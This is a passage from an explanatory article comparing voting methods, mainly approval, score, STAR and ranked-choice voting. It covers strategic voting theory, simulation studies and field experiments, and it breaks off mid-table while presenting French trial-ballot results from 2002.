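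With four or more candidates, the best ballot can have a gap, where the voter should approve one candidate but not another they prefer. For example, a voter who thinks the only possible ties are between their first and second choices and between their third and fourth should approve the first and the third. These beliefs are strange because they imply that the second choice could tie with the favourite but with nobody else. Weber shows that the gap disappears if, for any two candidates, the ratio of their chances of being in contention with a third is the same whoever the third is.

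### Why strategic score voters use only two scores

The same arithmetic applies to score voting. In a large electorate, one ballot's points are very small compared with the totals, so giving B five points is about five times as likely to change the result as giving B one point. For the voter above, the expected gain from each point given to B is 7 × *p*(BC) − 3 × *p*(AB). If this is positive, the voter does best to give B the maximum score, and if it is negative, 0. A middle score is never better than both extremes, so when all voters are strategic, score voting becomes approval voting.

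Many voters will probably not exaggerate their ratings, which gives more influence to those who do. In the 100-voter example, A's supporters could turn B's win under score voting into a win for A just by lowering their scores for B. FairVote's *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* (2011) makes this its main objection to approval and score voting, claiming that strategic voters will always gain a significant advantage over less informed ones. "Always" is too strong, because exaggeration can also elect the candidate whom the exaggerators like least. But A's supporters do gain an advantage in this example, and Majority Judgment doesn't remove it.

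### Polls and voting equilibria

The threshold rule takes the chances of ties as given, but those chances depend on how everybody else votes. Myerson and Weber (1993) addressed this in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* by defining a voting equilibrium, in which each voter's ballot is the best one given the ties they expect, and the resulting totals make those expectations reasonable. One can think of it as the point at which another poll would change nobody's ballot.

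Their example is a majority that has divided between two similar candidates:

| Share of voters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Plurality has three equilibria. The whole majority can vote for A, it can vote for B, or it can split evenly, in which case C wins with 40 percent to 30 percent each for A and B. No one in the evenly split majority has a reason to switch, because A and B look equally likely to catch C.

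Approval voting also has three equilibria. In one, the whole majority approves A, only B's own supporters approve B, and A wins with 60 percent to C's 40 and B's 30. In the second, A and B trade places and B wins. In the third, one-third of each majority group approves both candidates, so all three candidates have 40 percent. These voters must think an A–B tie is exactly nine times as likely as a tie between either candidate and C, because at that ratio a voter with values of 10, 9 and 0 is indifferent to approving their second choice.

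So approval voting eliminates the equilibrium in which C is the clear winner, which is the outcome reformers most want to avoid. But C still has a real chance in the three-way tie, and approval voting doesn't determine whether the majority settles on A or B. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) finds that approval voting fully solves the majority's problem when its voters differ only in what they know about the candidates. It still works when some of these voters have opposite tastes, as long as there are not too many of them.

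Myerson and Weber also let the candidates choose their positions. Under approval voting the likely winner takes the median voter's position, while plurality puts little restriction on where the winner of a three-way race stands. Under plurality, voters may ignore a moderate simply because they expect others to do so.

### The leader rule

Myerson and Weber's equilibria leave open how a voter should judge the chances of ties. Laslier supposes that each mark has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, a device known as the "Florida tremble" after the 2000 election. In a very large electorate, ties then differ enormously in likelihood. A tie between the expected leader and the runner-up is far more likely than any other, and any other candidate's most likely tie is with the leader. The best ballot follows from two comparisons, which Laslier (2009), in *The Leader Rule*, turned into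 a name:

1. Approve every candidate you prefer to the expected leader.
2. Approve the leader only if you prefer the leader to the runner-up.

Strength of preference no longer matters, because one tie is so much more likely than another that cut-offs of 3/7 and 4 give the same answer. *Heuristic Voting as Ordinal Dominance Strategies* (2018) derives the same rule without probabilities, by assuming a voter who worries first about a tie between the top two and then about ties with the leader. eigentaylor's blog post *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting* applies the rule to the 2000 election. A voter who preferred Nader to Gore and Gore to Bush should have approved Nader and Gore, whether Gore or Bush led. A voter who preferred Gore to Nader and Nader to Bush should have approved Gore, and added Nader only if Bush led.

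Laslier's main result is that if everyone follows the rule and the outcome matches expectations, with no ties, then the winner is the Condorcet winner. This follows because every voter approves exactly one of the top two candidates, so fewer than half approve the runner-up. The voters who approve a rival to the leader are exactly those who prefer that rival to the leader, and no rival has more approvals than the runner-up. A majority therefore prefers the leader to each rival.

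The 100-voter electorate settles quickly. Suppose polls put A first and B second. A's supporters approve only A, B's approve only B, and C's 40 supporters approve both C and B, because they prefer B to A. The totals are B 66, C 40 and A 34. Voters now see B leading C, so A's supporters add B and C's supporters drop B. The result is B 60, C 40 and A 34, and nobody changes their vote after that.

The process can also fail to settle, even when there is a Condorcet winner. eigentaylor passes on an example from Rob LeGrand, who worked out the leader rule independently in 2002. There are 100 voters and four candidates, and B narrowly beats each of the others one to one, by 56 to 44, 52 to 48 and 51 to 49. The other three beat one another in a cycle by much larger margins. If everyone follows the rule, the approvals are:

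| Expected leader (runner-up) | A | B | C | D | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (B) | 73 | 56 | 39 | 44 | A |
| A (B) | 48 | 52 | 66 | 27 | C |
| C (B) | 34 | 51 | 49 | 61 | D |
| B (C) | 48 | 51 | 49 | 44 | B |

B wins if voters already expect B to win. Otherwise the lead passes from D to A to C and back to D, while B stays second throughout. eigentaylor does not see this as a problem, because a candidate with 73 percent approval has a strong mandate. However, the winner depends on which poll happens to be the last before election day. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) finds that the leader rule may not be the best rule for voters who expect like-minded people to shift with them. Under a modified version of the rule, cycles and bad resting points seem to become more common as the number of candidates grows.

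### Núñez's counterexample

Matías Núñez found a failure of a different kind. *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting* describes an equilibrium in which a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first loses. Laslier's candidates gain and lose votes independently of one another. Núñez used a model of Myerson's in which the number of people who turn out is random, so candidates who share ballots rise and fall together, and this changes which ties are likely. An electorate built to satisfy the equilibrium conditions in the 2019 paper by Durand and colleagues shows how it happens:

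| Share of voters | Ranking | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | A > B > C | A |
| 24% | B > A > C | B |
| 50% | C > A > B | C and A |
| 1% | C > B > A | C and B |

A wins with 75 percent approval, against 51 percent for C and 25 percent for B, although 51 percent of voters rank C first. C has twice as many approvals as B, but all voters treat the race between A and B as the one that matters, because nearly every ballot that approves C also approves A. For C to catch A, the ballots approving C but not A, an expected 1 percent of the total, would have to match those approving A but not C, an expected 25 percent. For B to catch A, the ballots approving B, an expected 25 percent, would have to match those approving A, an expected 75 percent, which is less unlikely in the model.

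This equilibrium is hard to take as a forecast, because it depends on voters comparing the chances of two extremely unlikely ties. With 1,000 expected voters, each tie has a chance smaller than one in 10^50. If C's supporters noticed they were a majority and marked only C, C would win with 51 percent to A's 25. Still, the example shows that Laslier's guarantee depends on how he models uncertainty. Real uncertainty comes mostly from polling errors of several points, not from random turnout or stray marks. With errors that large, one tie may be only moderately more likely than another, and strength of preference would matter again.

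Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, studied how rare such failures are in three-candidate races. They prove that, under mild conditions, a Condorcet winner always wins in at least one equilibrium under approval voting. Among random electorates with a Condorcet winner, only 0.1 percent had an equilibrium in which somebody else won, counting only equilibria of the kind in the table, where strength of preference plays no part. They then simulated campaigns in which voters respond to a series of polls. The Condorcet winner won 99.96 percent of the time under approval voting and 66.1 percent under plurality. About 68 percent of the simulated approval voters marked a single name, so approval voting can work well even with heavy bullet voting, at least when voters are strategic and well informed.

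### The Burr dilemma

A more common problem arises whenever two strong candidates share the same supporters. In the approval version of the 100-voter example, ten of C's supporters approve B in every case. A's 34 supporters and B's 26 supporters each decide whether to approve the other group's candidate.

| Who bullet votes | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 60 | 70 | 40 | B |
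| Only A's group | 60 | 36 | 40 | A |
| Only B's group | 34 | 70 | 40 | B |
| Both groups | 34 | 36 | 40 | C |

A's group does best by bullet voting if B's group shares its approvals, because A then wins. But if B's group bullet votes, A's group has to share its approvals or C wins. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The political scientist Jack Nagel named the problem after Aaron Burr.

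Until 1804, each presidential elector cast two equal votes without saying which was for president. The candidate with the most votes became president if a majority of electors had voted for him, and the runner-up became vice president. In 1796 some Federalist electors who wanted John Adams to finish first withheld their second votes from his running mate, Thomas Pinckney. As a result, Thomas Jefferson, the opposing candidate, finished second and became vice president. In 1800 all 73 electors from Jefferson's party voted for both Jefferson and Aaron Burr, their intended vice president, and the two tied. The House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose Jefferson. The Federalists had avoided a possible tie between their own candidates by having one elector vote for John Jay instead of their intended vice president.

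Nagel (2006), in *A Strategic Problem in Approval Voting*, argues that the tie came less from miscalculation than from a tension built into approval voting. If the two camps cooperate fully, their candidates tie, and if they compete fully, the election works like plurality voting. The two equilibria in between favour whichever candidate leads early or, if they start level, the one who is "less cooperative and more treacherous".

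Electors in 1800 each had exactly two votes, so they were not quite using approval voting. The page *Approval voting in the first four USA presidential elections 1788-1800* argues that this limit made little difference if few electors wanted to support a third candidate. Smith and Smith, writing for a site that promotes score voting, accept Nagel's point as valid and agree that vote splitting can occur under approval voting. But they point out that Jefferson and Burr both finished ahead of their opponents in 1800, so the spiral of retaliation never happened. The most likely real case they identify is Portugal's 1986 presidential election.

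The severity of the dilemma depends on the numbers and on whether C's supporters prefer one rival to the other. In the 100-voter example, C wins outright only if at most three of A's 34 supporters and at most five of B's 26 approve both candidates, so cooperation between the two groups has to break down almost completely. Without the ten crossover approvals, B would need 15 of A's supporters instead of five to pass C. If a poll showed A with 60 approvals, C with 40 and B with 36, the 30 voters who had marked only C would have good reason to add B, whom they prefer to A, and B would win with 66. The dilemma is therefore worst when C's supporters are indifferent between A and B, as in Myerson and Weber's example. Laboratory experiments with divided majorities offer better evidence than theory on how often the majority actually loses this way.

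Score voting has the same problem. If A's and B's supporters each give the other's candidate 0, C wins with 200 points to 170 each for A and B. Smith and Smith reply that score voters can instead give their favourite 99 and the other candidate 97. That would keep C out, but a two-point gap barely helps either group's favourite beat the other, so both groups are still tempted to widen it.

### Two guarantees and STAR voting

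Reformers who argue about strategy often talk past each other because they care about different guarantees. The favourite betrayal criterion requires that voters never gain by giving their favourite less than full support. Later-no-harm requires that supporting additional candidates never hurts the favourite.

Under approval voting, marking a favourite can never hurt a voter, because the mark changes only the favourite's total. However, A's supporters can make A lose by also marking B. Score voting and Majority Judgment are like approval voting in both respects.

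Ranked-choice voting has the second guarantee. Officials look at a ballot's lower choices only after eliminating the higher ones, so the lower choices cannot harm the higher ones. Ranked-choice voting lacks the first guarantee, because voters can sometimes get a better result by ranking their favourite second. In the 100-voter example, if everyone ranks honestly, officials eliminate B, and A, the candidate C's supporters like least, beats C. If eight of C's 40 supporters rank B first and C second instead, the count is A 34, B 34 and C 32. Officials then eliminate C, C's 32 ballots go to B, and B beats A by 66 to 34.

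Which guarantee matters more depends on the voter. Under approval voting, supporters of a long shot such as Nader can approve both him and a stronger candidate with little risk, and ranking works about as well for them. Supporters of one of two strong, similar candidates take a real risk if they approve both, and ranked-choice voting removes that risk. Ranked-choice voting is riskier for supporters of a candidate like C, who is strong enough to outlast a compromise but too weak to win. Smith and Smith say their database has more real elections of this last kind, and name France in 2007, Peru in 2006 and Chile in 1970. They concede that the sample is too small for a firm conclusion, and they chose the cases themselves.

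STAR voting offers neither guarantee but is meant to make each failure smaller. A voter who gives A 5 and B 4 helps B reach the runoff, but if A and B are the finalists, the ballot counts as a full vote for A. A voter who gives both of them 5 has no say in that runoff, so STAR gives voters a reason to use the middle of the scale that score voting doesn't.

With the original scores, B wins the runoff against A by 66 to 34. A's supporters can gain by giving B a 0, because A then faces C and wins 60 to 40. If B's supporters retaliate by giving A a 0, C enters the runoff with 200 points and beats whichever of A and B gets in, because voters who gave both finalists 0 don't count. But if both groups give the other's candidate 1 instead of 0, the totals are B 204, C 200 and A 196, and B beats C by 60 to 40. Under STAR voting, voters can guard against C by giving the rival only one point, which secures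 a full vote in the runoff. A's supporters can still bury B when they feel safe from C. Voters can also gain by abandoning a favourite who would reach the runoff and lose, if a stronger second choice would take the favourite's place.

### Can the same opinions elect anyone?

Saari and Jill Van Newenhizen set out the case against approval voting in 1988. They called the problem indeterminacy, because the same rankings can produce different winners even when everybody votes sincerely. The 100-voter example is an extreme case. C always has 40 approvals. A can have from 34 to 60, depending on how many of B's supporters also approve of A, and B can have from 26 to 100, depending on how many of the other voters also approve of B. All six orders of finish are possible without any voter changing a ranking or casting an insincere ballot. Brams and Sanver (2005) show in *Critical Strategies Under Approval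 Voting* that the possible outcomes include the winners under ranked-choice voting, Condorcet methods and every method that awards points by rank.

Brams, Fishburn and Samuel Merrill answered that Saari and Van Newenhizen were describing responsiveness. Two voters with the same ranking may feel quite differently about the middle candidate, and approval voting lets that difference affect the result. This is a good answer when voters choose whom to approve based on what they think of the candidates. It is weaker when they choose based on guesses about who is ahead, because the result then also depends on the polls.

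The work on equilibria narrows the range considerably. In the 100-voter example, voters who follow the leader rule elect B, and C wins only if the majority almost completely fails to cooperate. But the rule helps only if voters know who the top two are, which was hard in a field as large as California's 61 candidates. The rule is also meant for single-winner elections and, as eigentaylor notes, doesn't apply cleanly when the top two advance to a runoff, as they do under approval voting in St. Louis. A supporter of one front-runner there may also want to help choose the opponent, and approving a second candidate can do that without keeping the favourite out of the runoff unless a third candidate is close behind.

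## Computer simulations of voting methods

Under cardinal methods, a majority can be divided, a Condorcet winner can lose, and voters can exaggerate their scores, but constructed examples don't establish how common these problems are. Researchers estimate their frequency by simulating thousands or millions of electorates and applying several voting methods to the same voters. Because the researchers assign how much each voter likes each candidate, which nobody can observe in a real election, they can compare the winner with the candidate who would have pleased voters most.

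### From invented voters to a percentage

A simulation usually has five steps:

1. Draw voters and candidates from a statistical model.
2. Give each voter a utility for each candidate.
3. Turn the utilities into ballots, using a rule for honest voters or a rule for strategic ones, who may first see a simulated poll.
4. Count the ballots under each method.
5. Rate each winner, repeat the whole process many times, and average.

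The simplest model, impartial culture, gives every voter random opinions, so no candidate is better liked than another except by chance. Spatial models place voters and candidates on one or more issue dimensions and assume that voters prefer candidates closer to them. Some newer models group voters into clusters, and others take voters' utilities from surveys.

Researchers rate the winners in two main ways. Condorcet efficiency is the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the method elects that candidate. Social utility efficiency, also called voter satisfaction efficiency, is the winners' average utility on a scale where picking a candidate at random scores 0 percent and always picking the best one scores 100 percent. Bayesian regret gives the same information without the scale, as the average amount by which the winner's utility falls short of the best candidate's. The utility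 measures add up different people's utilities, which Arrow thought meaningless, but in a simulation the model defines a common unit.

Suppose 100 voters stand on a line from 0 to 10, with candidates L at 2, M at 5 and R at 9. Each voter's loss of utility equals the distance to the winner:

| Voters | Position | Distance to L | Distance to M | Distance to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
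| 25 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 40 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | | 3.15 | 2.25 | 3.85 |

M is the Condorcet winner, by 65 to 35 over L and 60 to 40 over R, and has the smallest average distance. A randomly chosen candidate would have an average distance of 3.08. Plurality elects R, whose efficiency is (3.08 − 3.85) / (3.08 − 2.25), or about −92 percent, far worse than a random choice. Ranked-choice voting eliminates M and elects L, whose efficiency is −8 percent. If voters stretch their scores to fill a scale from 0 to 5 and round them, M wins under both score voting and STAR voting, with 350 points to 200 each for L and R under score voting.

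The result for approval voting depends on the approval threshold the programmer sets. If voters approve every candidate they rate above their own average, M gets 100 approvals and the method scores 100 percent. If they approve only candidates at least 40 percent of the way from their average to their favourite, each voter approves one candidate and R wins.

A full simulation adds up the gains over all the elections before dividing, so a single bad result has little effect. Plurality falls short of 100 percent even with two candidates, because a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority with a strong one. Weber's 1977 calculations, which the open-source library *Election Simulator 3000* reproduces, put plurality at 81 percent with two candidates, 75 percent with three, and 51 percent with ten.

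### How methods do with honest voters

Samuel Merrill, who later helped Brams and Fishburn defend approval voting against Saari, ran the best-known early comparison. *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) varied the numbers of candidates, voters and issues, and the spread of the candidates relative to the voters. Plurality did badly on both measures, while approval voting, runoffs and ranked-choice voting had mixed but generally intermediate results. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems*, by an advocate of a different method, reprints tables from Merrill's later book, *Making Multicandidate Elections More Democratic* (1988). The figures below are for five candidates, and each cell gives Condorcet efficiency followed by utility efficiency, both in percent.

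| Method | Random opinions | Two issues, candidates as spread out as voters | Two issues, candidates half as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 60 / 70 | 61 / 74 | 27 / 22 |
| Top-two runoff | 82 / 81 | 79 / 88 | 39 / 48 |
| Ranked-choice voting | 88 / 82 | 83 / 91 | 38 / 52 |
| Approval voting | 67 / 90 | 81 / 97 | 75 / 95 |
| Black's method (Condorcet) | 100 / 93 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 96 |

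The last column matters most for the case against plurality. When candidates cluster near the centre, those in the middle split the central voters, while the outermost candidates keep all the voters further out on their side. In a similar 1978 simulation with four closely spaced candidates, also reprinted by Accurate Democracy, plurality elected the candidate furthest from the centre 38 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for ranked-choice voting.

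Approval voting's utility efficiency is at least 90 percent in every column of the table, but the results don't support Brams and Fishburn's claim that Condorcet winners almost always win under it. In Merrill's spatial models, they win 73 to 84 percent of the time. When approval voting doesn't elect the Condorcet winner, it usually elects someone almost as well liked. Ranked-choice voting can elect the Condorcet winner more often, doing so 97 percent of the time with four unrelated issues and widely spread candidates, compared with 84 percent for approval voting. The two methods have equal utility efficiency in that case.

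Approval and Condorcet methods differ even less in survey data. *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures* (Merrill and Tideman, 1991) used Americans' ratings of presidential contenders from 1972 to 1984. The winners under approval and Condorcet methods had very similar average utility, while plurality winners had significantly lower average utility.

*Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, a larger study by Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), tested 54 voting rules on 126,637 three-candidate elections built from German surveys in which people rated politicians from −5 to 5. Its efficiency measure is stricter than Merrill's because it counts only how often the candidate with the highest total utility wins. The second column gives the share of elections in which no group of voters could have elected someone they all preferred by changing their ballots while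 everyone else's stayed the same.

| Method | Best candidate wins (%) | No group could gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 90.3 | 77.5 |
| Ranked-choice voting | 94.5 | 98.0 |
| Approval voting | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Score voting, ratings as given | 100 | 18.1 |
| Score voting, ratings stretched to the full scale | 95.5 | 70.3 |
| Minimax (Condorcet) | 95.2 | 84.6 |
| Condorcet–Hare | 95.2 | 98.0 |

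Score voting gets a perfect efficiency score because the measure adds up the same ratings as the method does. Its advantage over approval voting almost vanishes once the ratings are stretched. With honest voters and three candidates, all the serious alternatives to plurality are within about a percentage point of each other. Green-Armytage and colleagues prefer Condorcet–Hare, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the ranked-choice winner otherwise, because it loses almost no efficiency and is as hard to manipulate as ranked-choice voting.

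### How methods do with strategic voters

Approval and score voting do poorly in the second column of that table, which measures the opportunity for manipulation. To use that opportunity, a group of voters must know how everyone else will vote and act together, and its opponents must not respond. The column also treats any change from the ballot the programmer calls sincere as manipulation. For approval voting, that ballot approves every candidate of at least average utility to the voter, so supporters of the runner-up who stop approving the winner count as manipulators, though none of them misstates a preference. The results suggest that approval voters who ignore the polls would often regret where they drew the line between approved and unapproved candidates.

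Manipulation rates also vary with the source of the ballots. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026), which follows up a 2023 study by Durand, computed these rates for elections with at least five candidates from two datasets. Rules that theory predicts will behave alike had similar rates. But elections in FairVote's dataset were on average substantially harder to manipulate than those in the other dataset, so a rate from one set of ballots does not reliably predict the rate for another.

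Another approach is to simulate strategic voters. Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for score voting, simulated millions of elections under each of 720 sets of assumptions. *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, a page on the campaign's site, gives results for two of these sets and concludes that replacing plurality with score voting helps voters about as much as replacing a random winner with plurality did. With strategic voters, plurality scores 39.07 and 39.21 percent on the index, and ranked-choice voting scores exactly the same, which suggests that the two methods were electing the same candidates. That would happen under the harsh assumption that every ranked-choice voter ranks one of two presumed front-runners first, because one of them would then have an immediate majority and officials would never transfer a ballot.

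Jameson Quinn, then a graduate student in statistics, made a more careful attempt in 2017 with clustered voters, and with mixtures of honest and strategic ones. The Center for Election Science hosts the code. Quinn's results for voter satisfaction efficiency were roughly these:

| Method | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | about 75 | about 75 |
| Ranked-choice voting | 79 | 92 |
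| Score voting | 84 | 96 |
| Ranked Pairs (Condorcet) | 86 | 98 |
| Approval voting | 89 | 95 |
| STAR voting | 91 | 98 |

Ranked-choice voting scored 92 when all voters were honest and 79 when all were strategic. The lower figure deserves little weight because, as Quinn (2017) explained in *Simplified VSE graph*, a discussion-group thread, the modeled strategy suits a voter who is the only one using it, and a wholly strategic ranked-choice electorate is unlikely because normal people wouldn't think of it. Methods that use the median, like Majority Judgment, resisted strategy well but never scored above 92. In almost half of Quinn's simulated elections, the Condorcet winner also had the most first choices, so plurality elected that candidate, and the differences between methods came from the other elections.

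*STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023) builds on this model, simulating 10,000 electorates with six candidates. Voters saw an approval poll with random errors of about five points, which strategic voters used to judge who could win. STAR and a Condorcet method scored highest on voter satisfaction. Approval-based methods also did notably well when voters behaved in the way that led to the best outcome.

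The same paper measures how much a strategy pays. The program takes a group with something to gain and switches its members to the strategy one at a time, until the winner changes. It then records how much better or worse off the last voter to switch is, as a percentage of the gap between that voter's favourite and the average candidate. Here is the most rewarding of the targeted strategies for each method:

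- Plurality: abandon the favourite for a stronger candidate, 14 percent.
- Approval voting: draw the line between the two front-runners, 10 percent.
- Approval voting followed by a runoff, as in St. Louis: the same, 3 percent.
- Ranked-choice voting: abandon the favourite, 3 percent.
- STAR voting: exaggerate scores upwards but keep the order honest, 2 percent.

Every strategy backfired on average under the Condorcet method. This shows only that these strategies are poor, since Green-Armytage and colleagues found that a group could manipulate a closely related method in about 15 percent of their elections. The approval figure is essentially the gain from following Laslier's leader rule.

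Most of the evidence that STAR performs well comes from people associated with it. Wolk directs the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR, and the German study of 54 rules doesn't include it. But Quinn's model predates serious campaigning for STAR, and Wolk and colleagues say Quinn had hoped the model would favour methods like Majority Judgment. They publish their code and report broadly similar results with other voter models, with three to twelve candidates and with perfect polls.

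### Which voters candidates need

Simulations can also test the incentive behind Brams and Fishburn's prediction of less negative campaigns. Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, sorted simulated voters by how much they liked a given candidate, made one small group at a time like the candidate slightly more or less, and checked whether the result changed. If it did, the candidate had a reason to court those voters. The incentive is scaled so that an average voter has a value of 1.

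With five candidates and honest voters, the people most opposed to a candidate are worth almost nothing to that candidate under plurality, 0.31 under ranked-choice voting and 0.64 under a Condorcet method, which STAR closely resembles. Under approval voting, voters with a middling view of the candidate are the most valuable, because they are deciding whether to approve the candidate. Firm opponents still have some value, because they are less inclined to approve rivals if they dislike the candidate less.

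Ogren also sums up how unevenly each method distributes these incentives, with 0 meaning that all voters matter equally:

| Method | 3 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 0.178 | 0.287 |
| Ranked-choice voting | 0.114 | 0.172 |
| STAR voting | 0.080 | 0.028 |

Approval voting also becomes more uneven as more candidates run, but less so than ranked-choice voting. The differences between methods shrink when voters are strategic, and if every approval voter marked only a favourite, the incentives would be the same as under plurality. The simulations leave out donors, volunteers and deals between candidates. Ogren expects that counting donors and volunteers would pull candidates back towards their strongest supporters under every method.

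### Assumptions that change the ranking

Plurality comes last or nearly last in almost all of this work, whatever the assumptions. The order of the other methods depends more on the assumptions. Green-Armytage and colleagues tested their 54 rules on six sources of voters. The German surveys, the American surveys, a spatial model with eight issues and one of the random models gave very similar results. Impartial culture and a model with a single left–right line gave different results, and these are also the simplest models to program. In the single-line model, there is always a Condorcet winner and nobody ranks a middle candidate last, though real voters often do.

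For approval voting, the rule for drawing the line between approved and unapproved candidates matters more. The STAR paper draws it 40 percent of the way from the average candidate to the favourite, a rule Ogren tuned to be close to the best available without polls. The simulated voters therefore choose whom to approve rather well. Quinn tested the most common worry, that many voters will mark only their favourite, and found that results improved slightly when up to 70 percent did so. The remaining 30 percent can evidently be enough to lift a compromise candidate.

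Short ballots cause similar problems in simulations of ranked methods, and two recent studies disagree about how much. Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025), in *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, used American survey data to simulate more than half a million Senate elections under eight rules. Plurality and ranked-choice voting did worst on every measure, and the Condorcet rules were consistently ahead, even when voters left some candidates unranked. The model assumes that voters are never strategic. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) also starts from a national survey, and adapts an earlier model in which Condorcet methods elected more moderate winners than ranked-choice voting. That difference largely disappears when the model includes partial ballots.

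Simulations based on real ballots don't have to invent voters' preferences, but they still have to guess how people would vote under another method. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the U.S. House, ranked-choice voting eliminated Nick Begich, the Condorcet winner, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (2023) reworks those ballots for other methods. Under approval voting, the winner depends on how many people would have approved their second choice, which a ranking doesn't show. Under STAR, Begich wins the runoff against Peltola even if every voter gives their second choice only one star. He could lose only if both his supporters scored Palin highly far more often than hers scored him highly and almost none of Peltola's supporters scored him highly.

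## Experiments with voters in laboratories and polling places

Simulations of approval voting depend on a programmer's guess about how much voters must like a candidate to approve of them, while experiments let real people decide. In an election by mail, researchers can send each member of an organisation a trial ballot along with the official one, then match the two to see which other candidates each candidate's supporters would have approved. At a polling station, they can invite people who have just voted to try a second ballot. This reaches an ordinary electorate, but researchers can't match the ballots directly because the official vote is secret. In a laboratory, they can pay subjects according to who wins. The subjects then have a stake in the result, and the researchers know their preferences exactly, but only because the researchers assigned them.

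### A trial ballot by mail in 1985

The first major comparison took place at The Institute of Management Sciences (TIMS), a professional society. In April 1985 it mailed its members a non-binding approval ballot along with the official one. The trial ballot covered three contests with at least three candidates each, and members both marked the candidates they approved of and ranked the candidates. Of the 1,851 people who returned the official ballot, 1,579 (85 percent) also returned the trial ballot. Fishburn, already a leading advocate of approval voting, and John Little, the society's president, analyzed the results.

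Fishburn and Little (1986), in *An Experiment in Approval Voting*, report that approval voting would have changed a winner in two of the three contests. In one of them, A, B and C competed for a single office:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official votes | 166 | 827 | 835 |
| Approvals on 1,567 trial ballots | 417 | 1,038 | 908 |
| Approvals, extrapolated to all 1,828 voters | 486 | 1,224 | 1,054 |

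C won the office by 8 votes, but B would have won by about 170 under approval voting. Vote splitting does not explain the difference, because when Fishburn and Little used the rankings to reassign A's 166 supporters as if A had not run, B and C virtually tied. B was more widely approved among other candidates' supporters, with 43 percent of C's voters approving of B and only 27 percent of B's voters approving of C. A's voters also favoured B, by 36 percent to 23.

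On a trial ballot, B's and C's supporters lost nothing by approving each other's candidate. In a binding election, a C supporter who knew that the race was between B and C would have had good reason not to approve B. If all of B's and C's supporters had voted strategically in this way, A's supporters would have decided the result. At the rates above, they would have given B about 60 approvals and C about 38, and B would still have won, but by about 14 votes instead of 170.

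The other reversal is better evidence for approval voting. Five candidates competed for two seats, and members had two official votes. B finished first under both methods. A took the second seat officially but came fourth in approvals, because A had a loyal minority and little support beyond it. Only 14 percent of those who had not voted for A approved A, compared with 23 percent for C and 20 percent for D. The approval order was B, C, D, A, E, the same order the rankings give in one-to-one contests. In the remaining contest, plurality and approval voting chose the same winner.

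Many members approved more than one candidate. In the first contest, 46 percent of those who approved anybody marked one name and 49 percent marked two. Almost all members also voted sincerely in Laslier's sense. Of the 1,420 people who ranked the candidates in the five-candidate contest, only nine approved somebody while leaving out a candidate they had ranked higher. TIMS later adopted approval voting for its own elections.

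### French polling stations since 2002

France elects its president by a top-two runoff. In the first round on April 21, 2002, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen narrowly beat the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin, and advanced to the runoff against the sitting president, Jacques Chirac. Balinski, Laraki, Laslier and the economist Karine Van der Straeten had already arranged to test approval voting with real voters that day. Baujard and Igersheim (2010), in *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*, describe that experiment and a similar one they ran in 2007.

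The procedure copied a real election. Registered voters received a letter explaining the method about a week ahead. On election day, after casting their official votes, they could go to a second set of booths in the same room or next door, fill in a trial ballot, put it in an envelope and drop it into a locked box. Teams have repeated the exercise at each presidential election since.

| Year | Places | Polling stations | Participants | Share of those who voted there |
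|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Gy-les-Nonains, Orsay | 6 | 2,597 | 78% |
| 2007 | Louvigny, Cigné, Illkirch-Graffenstaden | 6 | 2,836 | 62% |
| 2012 | Louvigny, Saint-Étienne, Strasbourg | 5 | 2,340 | 54% |

*Voter Autrement 2017 for the French Presidential Election* (Bouveret, Blanch and colleagues, 2019) reports 6,358 participants at polling stations and 37,739 online. The stations were in Strasbourg, Grenoble, Hérouville-Saint-Clair, Crolles and Allevard-les-Bains, according to ENS de Lyon's *Research labs' collaborative initiatives putting the spotlight on political life*. Voters there tried approval, score and ranking ballots.

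People had little trouble with the ballots. They spoiled 10 of the 2,597 in 2002 and 23 of the 2,836 in 2007. In a questionnaire that about 1,200 of the 2007 participants answered, 67 percent said the principle of approval voting was clear and another 17 percent said it was "a little" clear. Score voting did slightly better, perhaps because French people are used to marks out of 20 from school. But voters who stop to fill in a questionnaire are probably more interested in voting methods than most.

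### Correcting for who took part

Volunteers are not a random sample of voters, and a handful of towns does not represent all of France. In 2002 relatively few of Le Pen's voters agreed to take part. In 2007 supporters of Nicolas Sarkozy, the mainstream-right candidate, were over-represented, and those of the centrist François Bayrou were slightly under-represented.

The researchers did not know how each participant in 2002 and 2007 had voted officially, so they inferred it. They weighted each candidate by how readily an approval turned into an official vote. In the 2002 data from Gy-les-Nonains, Chirac's weight was 1 and Bayrou's 0.5, so somebody who approved only those two had a two-thirds chance of having voted for Chirac. The researchers used the weights to estimate what the approvals would have been if the participants had matched the national electorate.

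| Candidate | Official first round (%) | Estimated national approval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **2002** | | |
| Chirac | 19.9 | 36.7 |
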